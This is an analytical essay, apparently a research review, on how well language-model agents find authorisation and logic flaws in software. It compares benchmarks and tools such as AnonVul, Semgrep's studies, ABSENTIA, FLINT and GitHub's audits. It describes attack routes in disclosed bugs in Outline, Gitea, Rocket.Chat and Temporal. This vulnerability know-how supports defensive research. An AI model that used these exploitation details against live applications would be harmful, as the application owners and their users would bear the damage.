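AnonVul has no matching set of memory-safety bugs for comparison, so a success rate of 23% doesn't show that the need to infer intent makes these flaws hard to find. The same agents might have done just as badly at finding buffer overflows in disguised programs within 20 minutes. The scoring is also strict, because an agent gets credit only for the one flaw that the researchers chose. GPT-5.4 found four real defects in Gitea and got no credit for them.

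Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, has published rough comparisons between types of flaw. It has a commercial interest in showing that models need help from such tools, though some of its results count against the idea that inferring intent is especially hard for them. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), two coding agents searched 11 open-source Python applications for six types of flaw, with much the same prompt for each type. Security researchers then checked all 445 reports by hand. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, was right in 13 of its 59 reports of insecure direct object references (IDORs), or 22%, but in only 2 of its 38 reports of SQL injection, or 5%. OpenAI's Codex did best on path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, with 8 of 17 reports correct. None of its 5 IDOR reports were correct.

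Claude did better than Codex on the flaw that depends on intent and worse on one that mostly doesn't. The percentages are the share of each agent's reports that were correct. Nobody knew how many flaws existed, so the share that the agents found is unknown. Modern web frameworks prevent most SQL injection, so there may have been very little to find.

A follow-up that November, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), added a third model and counted 15 real IDORs and 93 false alarms. It also sorted the reports by where the application checked permissions. When there was no check, or everything relevant was in one function or file, 14 of Claude's 22 reports were correct. When the checks were spread across several files or applied automatically by a framework, all 37 of its reports were wrong. (The breakdown contains one more correct report than Semgrep's total for Claude.) In Semgrep's examples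 from this second group, the route looks unprotected but a check elsewhere protects it, so reporting a flaw there is a mistake about what the program does. Other false alarms were mistakes about intent, such as reports that strangers could view profiles that the developers had made public.

A model can also misread a check that is present in the code. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a route for deleting access tokens in a business-intelligence application. Before the deletion, the code checks whether the caller may delete a token with a certain owner. But it fills in the caller as the owner instead of looking up who owns the token, so the check always passes. When the researchers showed a model this code and asked it to find authorisation flaws, it reported none. The intended rule is easy to guess, since the check is plainly meant to restrict deletions,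 but the model misjudged the check's effect.

The same researchers built a tool called FLINT, in which a model lists the sensitive operations and the checks that supposedly protect them, and a conventional program then verifies each check by tracing where its values come from. They tested it on 69 routes, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The model alone reported 46.7% of the vulnerable versions, and FLINT reported 85.2%. FLINT's verifier applies one general rule, that a user needs permission for any stored object their request selects, rather than inferring each application's policy. For this common type of flaw, many of the model's misses therefore seem to come from misreading what the code does.

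Other results fit better with the view that the models themselves are weak. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models each made five scans of an application with 27 real IDORs, the hardest of the four applications in the benchmark. All five models missed 19 of them. They found the flaws in file-download code but missed flaws with the same structure in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep's explanation is that the models learned the example of insecure file downloads, which appears in every tutorial, rather than the general principle. The models still made most of their findings after the researchers renamed the variables, so they weren't simply matching words.

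But Semgrep also had one of those models, GLM-5.2, look for server-side request forgery in the same application. In this attack, someone tricks a server into sending requests for them, which practically no application should allow. Across its scans, GLM-5.2 found 22% of the IDORs but only 5.6% of the request forgery flaws. Evidently, a model can miss most of the flaws in a large application even when finding them doesn't depend on inferring unstated rules.

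### Newer models and better context

Newer models do better than those in AnonVul. Semgrep's current benchmark contains 144 real IDORs and mainly measures *recall*, the share of them that a model finds. Claude Opus 4.8, AnonVul's best performer, had a recall of 14.3%. Claude Opus 5 reached 58.8% in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results...* (2026), but 38.2% eleven days later in its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Semgrep warns that results vary between runs and depend on how it matches reports to known flaws. Even the lower figure is more than two and a half times Opus 4.8's, so AnonVul probably understates what newer models can do.

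OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but that benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It doesn't require the model to work out what the code is supposed to do. OpenAI also raises the concern that models may have seen the flaws before.

The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on Semgrep's benchmark varied by a factor of 6.5 across three *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found 13.9% of the IDORs, but it ran inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep (2026) reports that its own product, which combines a model with program analysis, found 59.9%, though over 40% of that product's reports were false alarms. If the same model's score can vary this much, a low score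 is weak evidence about what the model can infer.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on 35 real logic flaws in C and C++ programs. One flaw, in the virtual machine manager libvirt, let a client with read-only access change how long libvirt waits for a reply. The client could disrupt the service by setting the time to zero. Every line of the function is correct, but the function lacks a check that similar functions in libvirt have.

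Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent that explored the code freely, found 5 of the 35 flaws in at least one of three runs. Opus 4.8 found 7, and GPT-5.4 found none. The researchers then built a system that shortlists functions likely to matter for security. It shows the model each function with the definitions it relies on and a summary of the program's users, protected resources and interfaces. The model must list the function's sensitive operations and the conditions that would make each one safe. With this help, Opus 4.7 found 20 flaws. Without the summary, it found 11 and missed the flaw in libvirt.

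The summary doesn't include rules about who may use which resource, so the model still had to infer them. Opus 4.7 evidently inferred many that it had missed when exploring alone, and Armillotta and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in how systems select and organise evidence, not in the models' ability. Their results leave room for doubt. The system produced about 1,700 false alarms along with the 20 correct findings, so some of the correct ones may have come from suggesting a very large number of conditions. The shortlist also included all 35 vulnerable functions, so in the other 15 cases the model had the right function to examine and still didn't identify the flaw. Some of those functions may depend on code further away than the system covers, but a weakness at inferring rules is the most natural explanation for the other misses.

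## The view that models can infer intent but search badly

An agent can't report a flaw in code it never reads, however well it infers what the developers wanted. Duarte and colleagues think this explains most of what agents miss. In their view, a model that reads the code for displaying invoices alongside the definitions of the site's data can see that every invoice belongs to an account, and can infer that other accounts shouldn't open it. But a real web application may have hundreds of routes. They argue that an agent without a plan lacks "direction rather than capability", because it reads whichever parts draw its attention and keeps no record of what it skipped.

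If this view is right, models should be good at telling intended behaviour from actual behaviour once they are looking at the right code. Anthropic says its models are good at this.

### Anthropic's claim about logic bugs

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's new model could "reliably distinguish" what code is meant to do from what it does. In their example, the model understands that a login function is meant to admit only authorised users, even if the code contains a bypass that lets others in. They also wrote that the model had found many logic bugs in web applications, including some that let strangers make themselves administrators, log in without a password or delete data remotely.

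Carlini and colleagues gave no success rate to support "reliably". Readers couldn't examine the web bugs, because Anthropic was withholding the details until the developers fixed them, and none had been fixed yet. Most of the report concerns memory-safety bugs, partly because a crash checker can confirm them. The login example is weak evidence about rules that differ between applications, because almost every login function has the same purpose, which is usually clear from its name.

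The model had help with searching, too. Anthropic ran many copies of the model and asked each to focus on a different file. Claude first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. The instructions for finding a bug were otherwise very short. So the results behind Anthropic's claim came from a directed search, as Duarte and colleagues recommend.

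### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models find. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the developers of open-source software, who had fixed 629 of them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the developers won't fix. The dashboard has no separate rate for logic flaws, so the 94.2% may mostly reflect the models' success with memory flaws.

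The dashboard lists 95 public records from CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, for 91 findings, four of which have two records each. About two thirds of the records concern memory-safety bugs. Only two are labelled "broken authorization" and three "auth bypass", and the labels are a rough guide. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GEM3N3N3 · rocketchat/rocket.chat* describes one of the three "auth bypass" bugs, which is really an injection flaw. The chat platform Rocket.Chat put a value from the web address into a database query without checking that it was plain text, which is wrong in any application. Another seven records concern software that fails to verify certificates, signatures or similar proofs of authenticity. Anthropic's definition counts these as logic bugs, but public standards set out most of what such software should check, so the model had less to infer.

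A few of the disclosed flaws do depend on the application's own rules. Gitea, the code-hosting software, issues "deploy keys", which each give an automated system access to a single project. When someone used a key to upload large files, Gitea treated them as the project's owner. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VN61PHA0 · go-gitea/gitea* explains that they could then obtain large files from the owner's private projects if they already knew the files' identifiers. Claude's analysis states the intended rule, that deploy keys exist to give narrow access to one project. Claude also had evidence in the code, where a comment states that the holder of a deploy key isn't really the owner.

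Finding a second flaw in Rocket.Chat required less knowledge of the product. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QXNF2N9K · rocketchat/rocket.chat* describes a file-deletion function that checked permissions only when the request came from a logged-in user. Strangers could therefore delete files that ordinary members could not, which no sensible policy would allow.

In Temporal, a system for running long automated workflows, the server checked the workspace ID in a request but then acted on a separate workspace name that the requester could choose. This let a user of one workspace delete workflows in another. Claude rated the flaw critical in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), but the dashboard now lists it as low. One reason may be that an attacker has to know or guess the victim's workflow ID, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability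 database. Such large disagreements are unusual, and Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated.

In each of these cases, the model read the code, worked out a rule and saw that the code broke it. This shows that Mythos Preview can do this, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar flaws it missed in code it read. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic "refuses to release details" and asks people to trust it. The dashboard has since provided many details, but no rate that would justify the word "reliably".

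### GitHub's audits

GitHub's Security Lab published more quantitative evidence in March 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to audit about 40 open-source projects, mostly web applications with many users. The audits had three stages.

In the threat-modelling stage, the model divides a project into components and records what each one is for, where outside input enters it, and what an ordinary user can do with it. A component's purpose can make a suspicious operation harmless. For example, if a tool exists to run its user's scripts, a user who tricks it into running a command gains nothing.

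In the suggestion stage, the model lists types of flaw that each component might have. GitHub had to tell it not to investigate them yet. In the audit stage, the model starts over without its earlier conversation and treats every suggestion as unverified. To report a flaw, it has to describe a realistic attack, cite files and line numbers, and show that the attacker gains a privilege in a way the component isn't intended to allow. GitHub also tells the model that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

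The model suggested 1,003 possible flaws and judged 139 of them to be real. After removing duplicates, GitHub's researchers had 91 left to check by hand. They judged 19 serious enough to report and rejected 52 as minor and 20 as false.

GitHub says that none of the 20 false reports was a hallucination. Some were wrong because of protections outside the code, such as a web browser's own defences. In others, the model overlooked one of the application's several layers of authentication. These are mistakes about what the system does, not what it is meant to do, which fits the view that inferring intent isn't the models' main weakness.

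One of the serious flaws was in Outline, a web application in which teams write and share documents. People with read-write access to a document may edit it, but only its administrators are supposed to decide who else has access. The server made roughly these checks:

```
To add a person:  requester needs "manageUsers" on the document
To add a group:   requester needs "update" on the document
                  requester needs "read" on the group
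```

Suppose Ana has read-write access to a document and belongs to a group called Support. She can't add a person to the document, but she can ask the server to add Support with administrator permission. The server checks that she is allowed to update the document and see the group. Both checks pass, because she has write access and any regular member of the team can see the group. The server then makes everyone in Support an administrator of the document, including Ana, who can now remove other people or delete the document.

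The model found this flaw the first time GitHub ran the audit on Outline. Its report compares the two routes and treats the stronger check, the one for adding a person, as the intended rule for groups too. GitHub's researchers confirmed that the attack worked as the model had described, and Outline fixed the flaw within three days.

A tool that only looked for inconsistent checks could also have found the Outline flaw, but it would have flagged harmless inconsistencies too. The model sometimes recognised these. In one audit, it found that people with read-only access to a document could duplicate it and edit the copy. It did not classify this as a security problem, because they could already paste the text into a new document. Reaching that conclusion required considering what the restriction was protecting.

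Other flaws exposed customers' personal data. In the shop software WooCommerce, any logged-in customer could see the names, addresses and phone numbers on guests' orders. In Spree, another shop system, people who weren't logged in could read guests' addresses by trying one number after another. GitHub says such flaws had gone unnoticed for years.

### How much the 25% figure shows

GitHub concluded that language models are "particularly good at finding logic bugs". It pointed to the business logic category, where the model classified 25% of its own suggestions as real, the highest rate of any category.

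That figure comes from only 24 suggestions, of which the model upheld 6. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 45%, which includes the 13.9% rate for all categories together. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because GitHub audited most projects more than once and some of the six may be the same flaw. Some may also be false or minor, because these are the model's verdicts from before manual review, and GitHub reports the results of that review only for all categories combined.

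GitHub also sorts most of the suggestions into two larger groups. The model upheld 72 of 439 suggestions about logic, including access control and authentication (16.4%), and 60 of 501 about technical flaws such as injection (12.0%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, it would be hard to interpret, because the rate depends on which flaws the model suggested. A model could get a high rate by suggesting only the most obvious ones.

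These rates therefore don't show that models are better at finding logic flaws than technical ones. But if inferring intent were the main obstacle, one might expect the model to have trouble confirming logic flaws after it had thought of them, and there is no sign of that here.

Unlike GitHub's study, Duarte and colleagues' experiment includes an estimate of how many flaws the model missed and a comparison with the same model working without the three stages.

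### One agent for every route

Their system, ABSENTIA, reads an application's source code without running it. An agent first works out which programming framework, database and login library the application uses, and how it controls who may see which records. Some applications base access on who owns a record, some on the user's role, and some on both.

Two more agents then read the request-handling files and write search patterns for this application. One pattern might find every place the code declares a route, and another every place it looks up the current user. An ordinary program runs the patterns and builds a graph that links each route to the code that serves it, the checks that run before it, the input it reads and the database queries it makes.

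ABSENTIA assigns each route in the graph its own agent, which reads the route's code and follows it into other files as far as necessary. The agent lists the properties that the route should guarantee, finds the code that is supposed to enforce each one, and tries to describe a request that the property forbids but the application would accept. For the invoice display, the property might be that only the account that owns an invoice can read it, and a request from Ben for Ana's invoice would violate it. If the agent succeeds, it reports the property, the relevant lines of code, the request and its effect. Duarte and colleagues call this *invariant falsification*.

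The last stage looks for routes that are dangerous together, such as one that lets users choose the name of an uploaded file and another that displays files without checking them. No flaw in the test required combining routes, so this stage didn't contribute to the results.

Duarte and colleagues ran the test on BAC-Bench, their collection of the 30 published access-control flaws that CodeQL and Semgrep failed to find. The flaws come from 25 open-source applications, with medians of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of code. For each flaw, BAC-Bench includes the code before and after the fix. A tool gets full credit only if it reports the flaw in the first version and not in the second.

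ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws but still reported 2 of them after they were fixed, so it earned full credit for 17. Duarte and colleagues also asked ABSENTIA's underlying model to audit the same applications without the graph or the route-by-route procedure. This plain agent found 3 flaws. It used an average of only 59 of the 200 turns allowed per application. It declared the audit finished in 24 of the 30 runs and reached its text limit in the other 6.

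The model was MiniMax M2.5, which came last of the six in Yang and colleagues' AnonVul tests, succeeding in 4.55% of attempts. With ABSENTIA, it found 63% of the flaws in BAC-Bench. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because AnonVul required a working attack on a disguised application, while BAC-Bench accepted a written report and left the application's name visible. But the plain agent found only 10% of the flaws in BAC-Bench using the same model, so neither the model nor the flaws can explain the difference between 10% and 63%.

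The model is unlikely to have memorized the flaws. MiniMax gives June 2025 as the end of the training data for this family of models, though not for M2.5 specifically, and the earliest of the 30 flaws became public in July 2025. Any memorization would also have helped the plain agent, which used the same model.

### Which part of the system helps

Duarte and colleagues also tested a version of ABSENTIA that gave each route its own agent but didn't ask the agents for properties or for requests that would violate them. They had Claude Opus 4.8 check a sample of the reports from each version against the code.

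| Version | Flaws found, of 30 | Reports per application | Reports that Opus 4.8 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with stated properties | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving each route its own agent. When asked for the properties, the agents found one more flaw, which is within the variation between runs. This supports the search explanation more strongly than the overall score does. If the agents had been failing to consider what the developers intended, an instruction to write it down should have helped them find more flaws. An agent assigned to a route apparently infers enough about its purpose without being asked.

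Stating the properties reduced the number of reports by about a third without reducing the total number of flaws found. It is less clear whether the remaining reports were more accurate. Opus 4.8 rated them as more accurate, but a security researcher who checked a sample without knowing which version had produced each report confirmed 42% of those with stated properties and 43% of those without.

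ABSENTIA produced a large number of reports, but it still reported the flaw after the fix in only 2 of 19 cases, so it was not finding flaws by reporting almost everything. To earn credit, a report also had to identify the rule that the code broke. A language model judged whether it had, and a security researcher who repeated 85 of these judgments agreed with 81.

A better objection is that ABSENTIA did far more work. It ran a separate agent for each of several hundred routes, which cost a median of $44 per application and up to $316 for the largest. A fairer control would run the plain agent repeatedly until it had cost as much, then combine the results. It might then find considerably more than 3 flaws, since separate runs would probably read different parts of the code. GitHub recommends repeating its own audits because a second run can produce entirely different results. But Yang and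 colleagues gained little by raising their agents' limits to an hour and $50, so extra effort doesn't seem to help much if the agent has no system for using it.

### The flaws that remain

ABSENTIA missed 11 of the 30 flaws. For 3, the vulnerable route was missing from the graph, so no agent examined it. For the other 8, an agent read the right route but didn't report the flaw. So once ABSENTIA has organised the search, most of the remaining misses are errors of judgement.

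A simple formula shows how the two causes combine. Let *c* be the share of vulnerable routes that a system examines and *j* the share of those that it judges correctly. The share of flaws that it finds is then *c* × *j*. For ABSENTIA, this is

27/30 × 19/27 = 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.63.

The plain agent found 10% of the flaws. If it judged the routes it examined as well as ABSENTIA did, it must have examined about 14% of the vulnerable ones (0.10 / 0.70). In an application with 220 routes, 14% would be about 31 routes, which seems plausible for an agent that takes 59 turns.

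On these assumptions, perfect judgement would raise the plain agent's score only from 10% to 14%, because the agent would still miss everything it didn't examine. Examining every route would raise its score to 70%. ABSENTIA would gain more from better judgement. Its score would rise from 63% to 90% with perfect judgement, but only to 70% if it examined every route. Whether search or judgement is the bigger problem therefore depends on how well someone has already organised the search.

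But the assumption that both systems judge equally well is doubtful. An agent examining a whole application may read a route less carefully than one examining only that route. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents came across both Keycloak's token exchange and the disabled account but never connected them. If the plain agent also read some vulnerable routes without seeing the problem, part of ABSENTIA's advantage comes from better judgement rather than wider coverage. Giving each route its own agent improves both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

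Duarte and colleagues tested how much the remaining errors depended on the model by giving the 27 routes to a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5. It reported 22 of the flaws, compared with MiniMax's 19, but missed one that MiniMax had found, which left 4 that neither model reported. The difference of three flaws could be due to chance. When the researchers ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the benchmark's eight smallest applications, the result changed between runs for two of them. The other six gave the same result every time, including two that ABSENTIA always missed, so at least some of the misses aren't due to chance.

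The 8 misjudged routes aren't necessarily failures to infer intent. An agent may have guessed the wrong rule, or guessed the right one and wrongly concluded that the code enforced it. The second mistake is common, as Yang, Kang and colleagues found with the access-token deletion check that always passed.

Duarte and colleagues also ran ABSENTIA on two OWASP test suites for injection flaws, which don't depend on what the developers intended. Averaged over the types of injection, it found 85% of the flaws in the Python suite and all of those in the Java suite, compared with 63% of the access-control flaws. The injection suites are artificial programs, which are probably easier to analyse than real applications, so this gap is only weak evidence that flaws that depend on intent stay harder to find even with a systematic search. ABSENTIA also wrongly reported 42% of the safe cases in Python and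 62% of those in Java, so it readily reported flaws of any kind. With Claude Sonnet 5 in place of MiniMax, the false alarms in Python fell to 14%, while the share of flaws found rose to 95%.

Armillotta and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 4.7 on C and C++ programs look much the same. In both experiments, the model found far more flaws when it was directed to the right code, but it still missed between 30% and 43% of the flaws in that code.

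The search explanation is also better supported for some rules than for others. Half of the flaws in BAC-Bench are IDORs, where the broken rule is usually some version of "people may only use what is theirs", and another third are operations with no permission check. ABSENTIA's designers knew what kind of rule mattered and built it to work out who may see which records in each application. An agent might not think of a developer's more unusual rules even while reading the right route. Yang and colleagues' agents never found a flaw that depended on what something meant in its context, and BAC-Bench has too few unusual rules to show whether searching route by route would have helped them.

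## The view that the difficulty lies in checking the answer

On the fourth view, models suggest both kinds of flaw well enough, and the difficulty is in checking their suggestions. A crash test for a suspected buffer overflow lets an agent discard its wrong guesses and gives developers a reason to believe the rest. There is no such test for a suspected authorisation flaw, so the right guesses stay mixed in with the wrong ones.

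### How AddressSanitizer confirms a memory error

AddressSanitizer uses an area called shadow memory to record which memory a program may use. Each shadow byte covers eight bytes of the program's own memory and records how many of them are in bounds. The sanitizer also puts a forbidden strip on either side of every buffer. When the program releases a block of memory, the sanitizer marks the block as forbidden and delays its reuse. The compiler adds a small check of the shadow byte before each read and write.

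Suppose a program copies 41 characters into a 40-byte buffer. The last character would land in the forbidden strip, so the check stops the program and prints the location of the error. The check doesn't depend on what the buffer is for, because the program declares the buffer's size. The tool can miss errors, since it checks only the code that a test runs, and it may miss a write that jumps over the strip into another buffer. But almost all the errors it reports did occur.

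Carlini and colleagues rely on tools that recognise when a program does something forbidden. Anthropic sent the developers of Firefox 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all proved real, so the underlying rate of false reports is probably below 3%. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had a similar experience with an Anthropic scanner that runs AddressSanitizer. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) recounts that 372 reports arrived in one email, with crash logs and steps to reproduce each bug, and that the maintainer spotted no false ones. Carlini and colleagues write that they lose this near-perfect validation for logic bugs, because the program never does anything that a tool could recognise as forbidden.

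After a crash is confirmed, people still have to answer some questions, such as whether an attacker could use the bug. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a critical blog post, compares the 112 Firefox reports with only 22 published vulnerabilities. One published record can cover several bugs, but many real bugs are also useless to an attacker.

Google's BigSleep, an agent that reviews new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine and writes test cases for the bugs it finds, filed 441 reports in six months. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counts 95 of these that were labelled "vulnerability". After Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, 45 remained. The same steps reduced a conventional fuzzer's count from 178 to 37.

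Severity is even harder to establish automatically. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, it depends on how people deploy the software, which the source code rarely shows. Of the 27 findings in the article, 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. This is a much lower rate of agreement than the 88% on Anthropic's own dashboard, though 27 is a small sample.

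### Why a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms

When no crash confirms a suspected flaw, somebody has to judge whether it is real. Because most routes are sound, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 routes have an authorisation flaw. These numbers are illustrative. A judge, human or model, recognises 90% of the flawed routes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 flawed routes and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 reports are right, or about 8%. In general, if *r* is the share of routes with a flaw, *d* the share of flaws that the judge recognises and *f* the share of sound routes that it wrongly flags, then

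share of reports that are right = *r* × *d* / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

| Sound routes wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

A tool with a reliable crash check belongs in the bottom row, where it doesn't matter how rare flaws are. In the top row, a reviewer who takes an hour to check each report needs 12 hours to find each real flaw. Armillotta and colleagues' system did worse, with about 1,700 false alarms for 20 correct findings.

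Searching in the right places also helps with checking. If one route in five had a flaw, the judge in the top row would be right 69% of the time. A good shortlist makes a mediocre judge more useful, so the search and checking explanations overlap.

A second judge also helps, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two judges with the error rates in the top row would both flag 81 flawed routes and 99 sound ones, so 45% of their joint reports would be right. Anthropic's procedure for Mythos Preview includes such a step, in which another copy of the model reads each bug report and assesses whether the bug is real and interesting. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Kang and colleagues asked a model two questions about the token-deletion code whose check always passes. It reported no flaws when asked for them, and it cited the useless check when asked whether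 anything restricted the deletion.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

A model can also write its own check. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and callers, then proposes a property that should hold for all valid inputs. For a sorting function, the property might be that no item in the output is larger than the next. A testing tool then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. If the tool finds one, the agent checks whether the code or the test is at fault before writing a report.

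One of its properties was that NumPy's generator for the Wald distribution, which covers only positive numbers, should never return a negative one. It sometimes did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. Another property was that Easter falls on a Sunday. The date library dateutil broke this rule in some years when using the Julian calendar, but its maintainers said this was intended because the calendars differ.

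In both cases the test did fail, which proved that the code broke the property but not that anyone wanted the property to hold. Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on more than 100 Python packages and got 984 reports. They examined 50 by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They also had the model score all the reports against a list of criteria, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. The checking view predicts a gap in the direction seen here, between 56% and the 100% for the Firefox reports, and the model's own scoring closed much of it. But the Firefox reports came from a newer model and different software, so the gap doesn't measure the value of AddressSanitizer.

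### Four methods without a general check

In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026), Anthropic's security researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs.

In *fuzzing*, the model writes checks for a rule and a fuzzer generates inputs to test them. *Symbolic execution* runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs, collects the conditions along each path through the code, and uses a solver to search for values that would break the rule. In *agentic code review*, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to show that the code always obeys a rule, and any step it can't justify may point to a bug.

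For the invoice display, such a proof must show that every invoice the route returns belongs to the customer who asked for it. The route looks up the invoice by number, so the proof needs a line of code that links that invoice to the customer's account. The route has no such line, so the proof fails at the lookup.

The test used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. They came from the database SQLite, the compression tools zstd and brotli, and image-png, which handles PNG images. Each method had three runs at each bug. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the results for Claude Mythos 5 when the researchers told it which rule the code broke:

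| Method | Bugs found, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 |
| Agentic code review | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 1 |

When the model had to work out the rule itself, code review did best with 11 bugs, and informal proofs found 8.

Anthropic concluded that the simplest methods worked best. This is probably because fuzzing and symbolic execution need the rule in a form a computer can test, and then have to reach the unusual state in which the code breaks it. A fuzzer may run for a long time without creating that state, and the number of paths symbolic execution must follow grows very quickly with the program's size. A model that reads the code can go straight to the suspicious step.

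These results are evidence against the view that models fail to find logic bugs because checking the answer is difficult. Fuzzing, which has a built-in automatic check, found only one bug even after the model knew the rule, while informal proof, which has no such check, found all 21. Knowing the rule made far more difference than having an automatic check. But a statement of the broken rule also hints at where to look, so better inference can't explain the whole rise from 8 to 21.

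The numbers are less informative about false alarms because they count old bugs that the model found again, which the researchers already knew were real. On unfamiliar code, somebody would have to sort the right reports from the wrong ones. For example, the models also found 316 bugs beyond the set of 21 in old versions of the target projects. Developers had already fixed or recorded 189 of them, which is good evidence that those are genuine. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers.

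The researchers also searched for new bugs, and many of their findings came with a way to check them. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs that users load into the kernel are safe to run. In one error, dating from 2020, the verifier wrongly applied a rule about null pointers to a 32-bit comparison and so allowed a dangerous memory read. A program that the verifier accepts and that then misuses memory is enough to prove such an error.

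Claude also found several dozen cases in which the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, failed to uphold the language's guarantees. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts even though the program reads memory after releasing it. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects such errors, confirms the error. Even so, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had developers who know Rust well verify the example before filing it, and other candidates are still waiting for people to check them.

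Code review found a flaw in macOS that let any local user take ownership of system files and gain full control of the computer. Here too, a successful attack is convincing on its own, because no operating system is meant to let ordinary users do that. The company's search for new bugs therefore worked without one general check, but it concentrated on software with strict, widely known rules, and a home-made invoicing site has fewer such rules.

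Some models seem to need more structure than others. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker open model, found only 3 of 30 access-control flaws until ABSENTIA gave each route its own agent. The applications in that test were large and quite different from a compression library, so the result isn't directly comparable with Mythos 5's 11 out of 21. Progress on Anthropic's 21 bugs is more informative. Without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs didn't become easier to confirm, so most of the improvement presumably came from the models. The newer models have memorized part of the set, which may explain some of the gain.

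Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A program checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But somebody still has to decide whether the stated property is the one the developers want.

### Making the defence prove itself

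FLINT, the tool by Yang, Kang and colleagues, partly substitutes for a crash check. The model lists a route's sensitive operations and protective checks, but it never determines whether the route is vulnerable.

The verifier makes that decision, and it treats the two lists differently. It accepts the list of operations as it stands, because an unnecessary entry can only cause a false alarm. It accepts a protective check only after confirming in the code that the check concerns both the user making the request and the object in question, that failing it ends the request, and that it grants enough authority (permission to read, for instance, doesn't justify a deletion).

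In the token-deletion case, the model first listed the deletion but no checks. The verifier fetched more of the code and returned the objection that nothing restricted who could delete the token. The model then cited the permission check. The verifier found that none of the values in that check came from the stored token, so it rejected the defence and kept the deletion on the list of flaws. If the verifier can't decide whether a defence holds, it marks the case as a lead for someone to follow up.

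Yang, Kang and colleagues tested the verifier with 2,926 fabricated claims and 34 programs designed to defeat it. None of these caused it to accept an unprotected operation. In popular open-source applications, FLINT found 112 previously unknown, exploitable flaws (the match with the Firefox figure is a coincidence). The verifier can't check an operation that the model leaves off the list, so the tool still depends on the model to identify the operations that matter.

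FLINT also depends on its one general rule, that a user needs permission for any object their request selects. Under that rule, the invoice display is a flaw at both firms, even though one of them shares its invoices on purpose. The designers exclude links that deliberately share a document with anyone who has the link, since these would break the rule by design. FLINT therefore reliably determines whether a check protects an object, but it assumes that the developers wanted a check.

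### Stolen money as proof

Smart contracts come closer to having a general check for logic flaws. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to rules in its code. Maaz and colleagues write that almost all the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's work on smart contracts were logic bugs. Yet an attack on a contract is often unmistakable, because the attacker ends up with the contract's money.

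The benchmark EVMbench uses this evidence. It contains 120 flaws from 40 collections of contract code, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). In its exploitation task, an agent sends transactions to a private copy of the Ethereum blockchain, and the grader checks what changed, such as account balances. If an attacker starts with 10 units of currency and finishes with 110, while the contract has lost 100, anyone can suspect a flaw without reading a specification.

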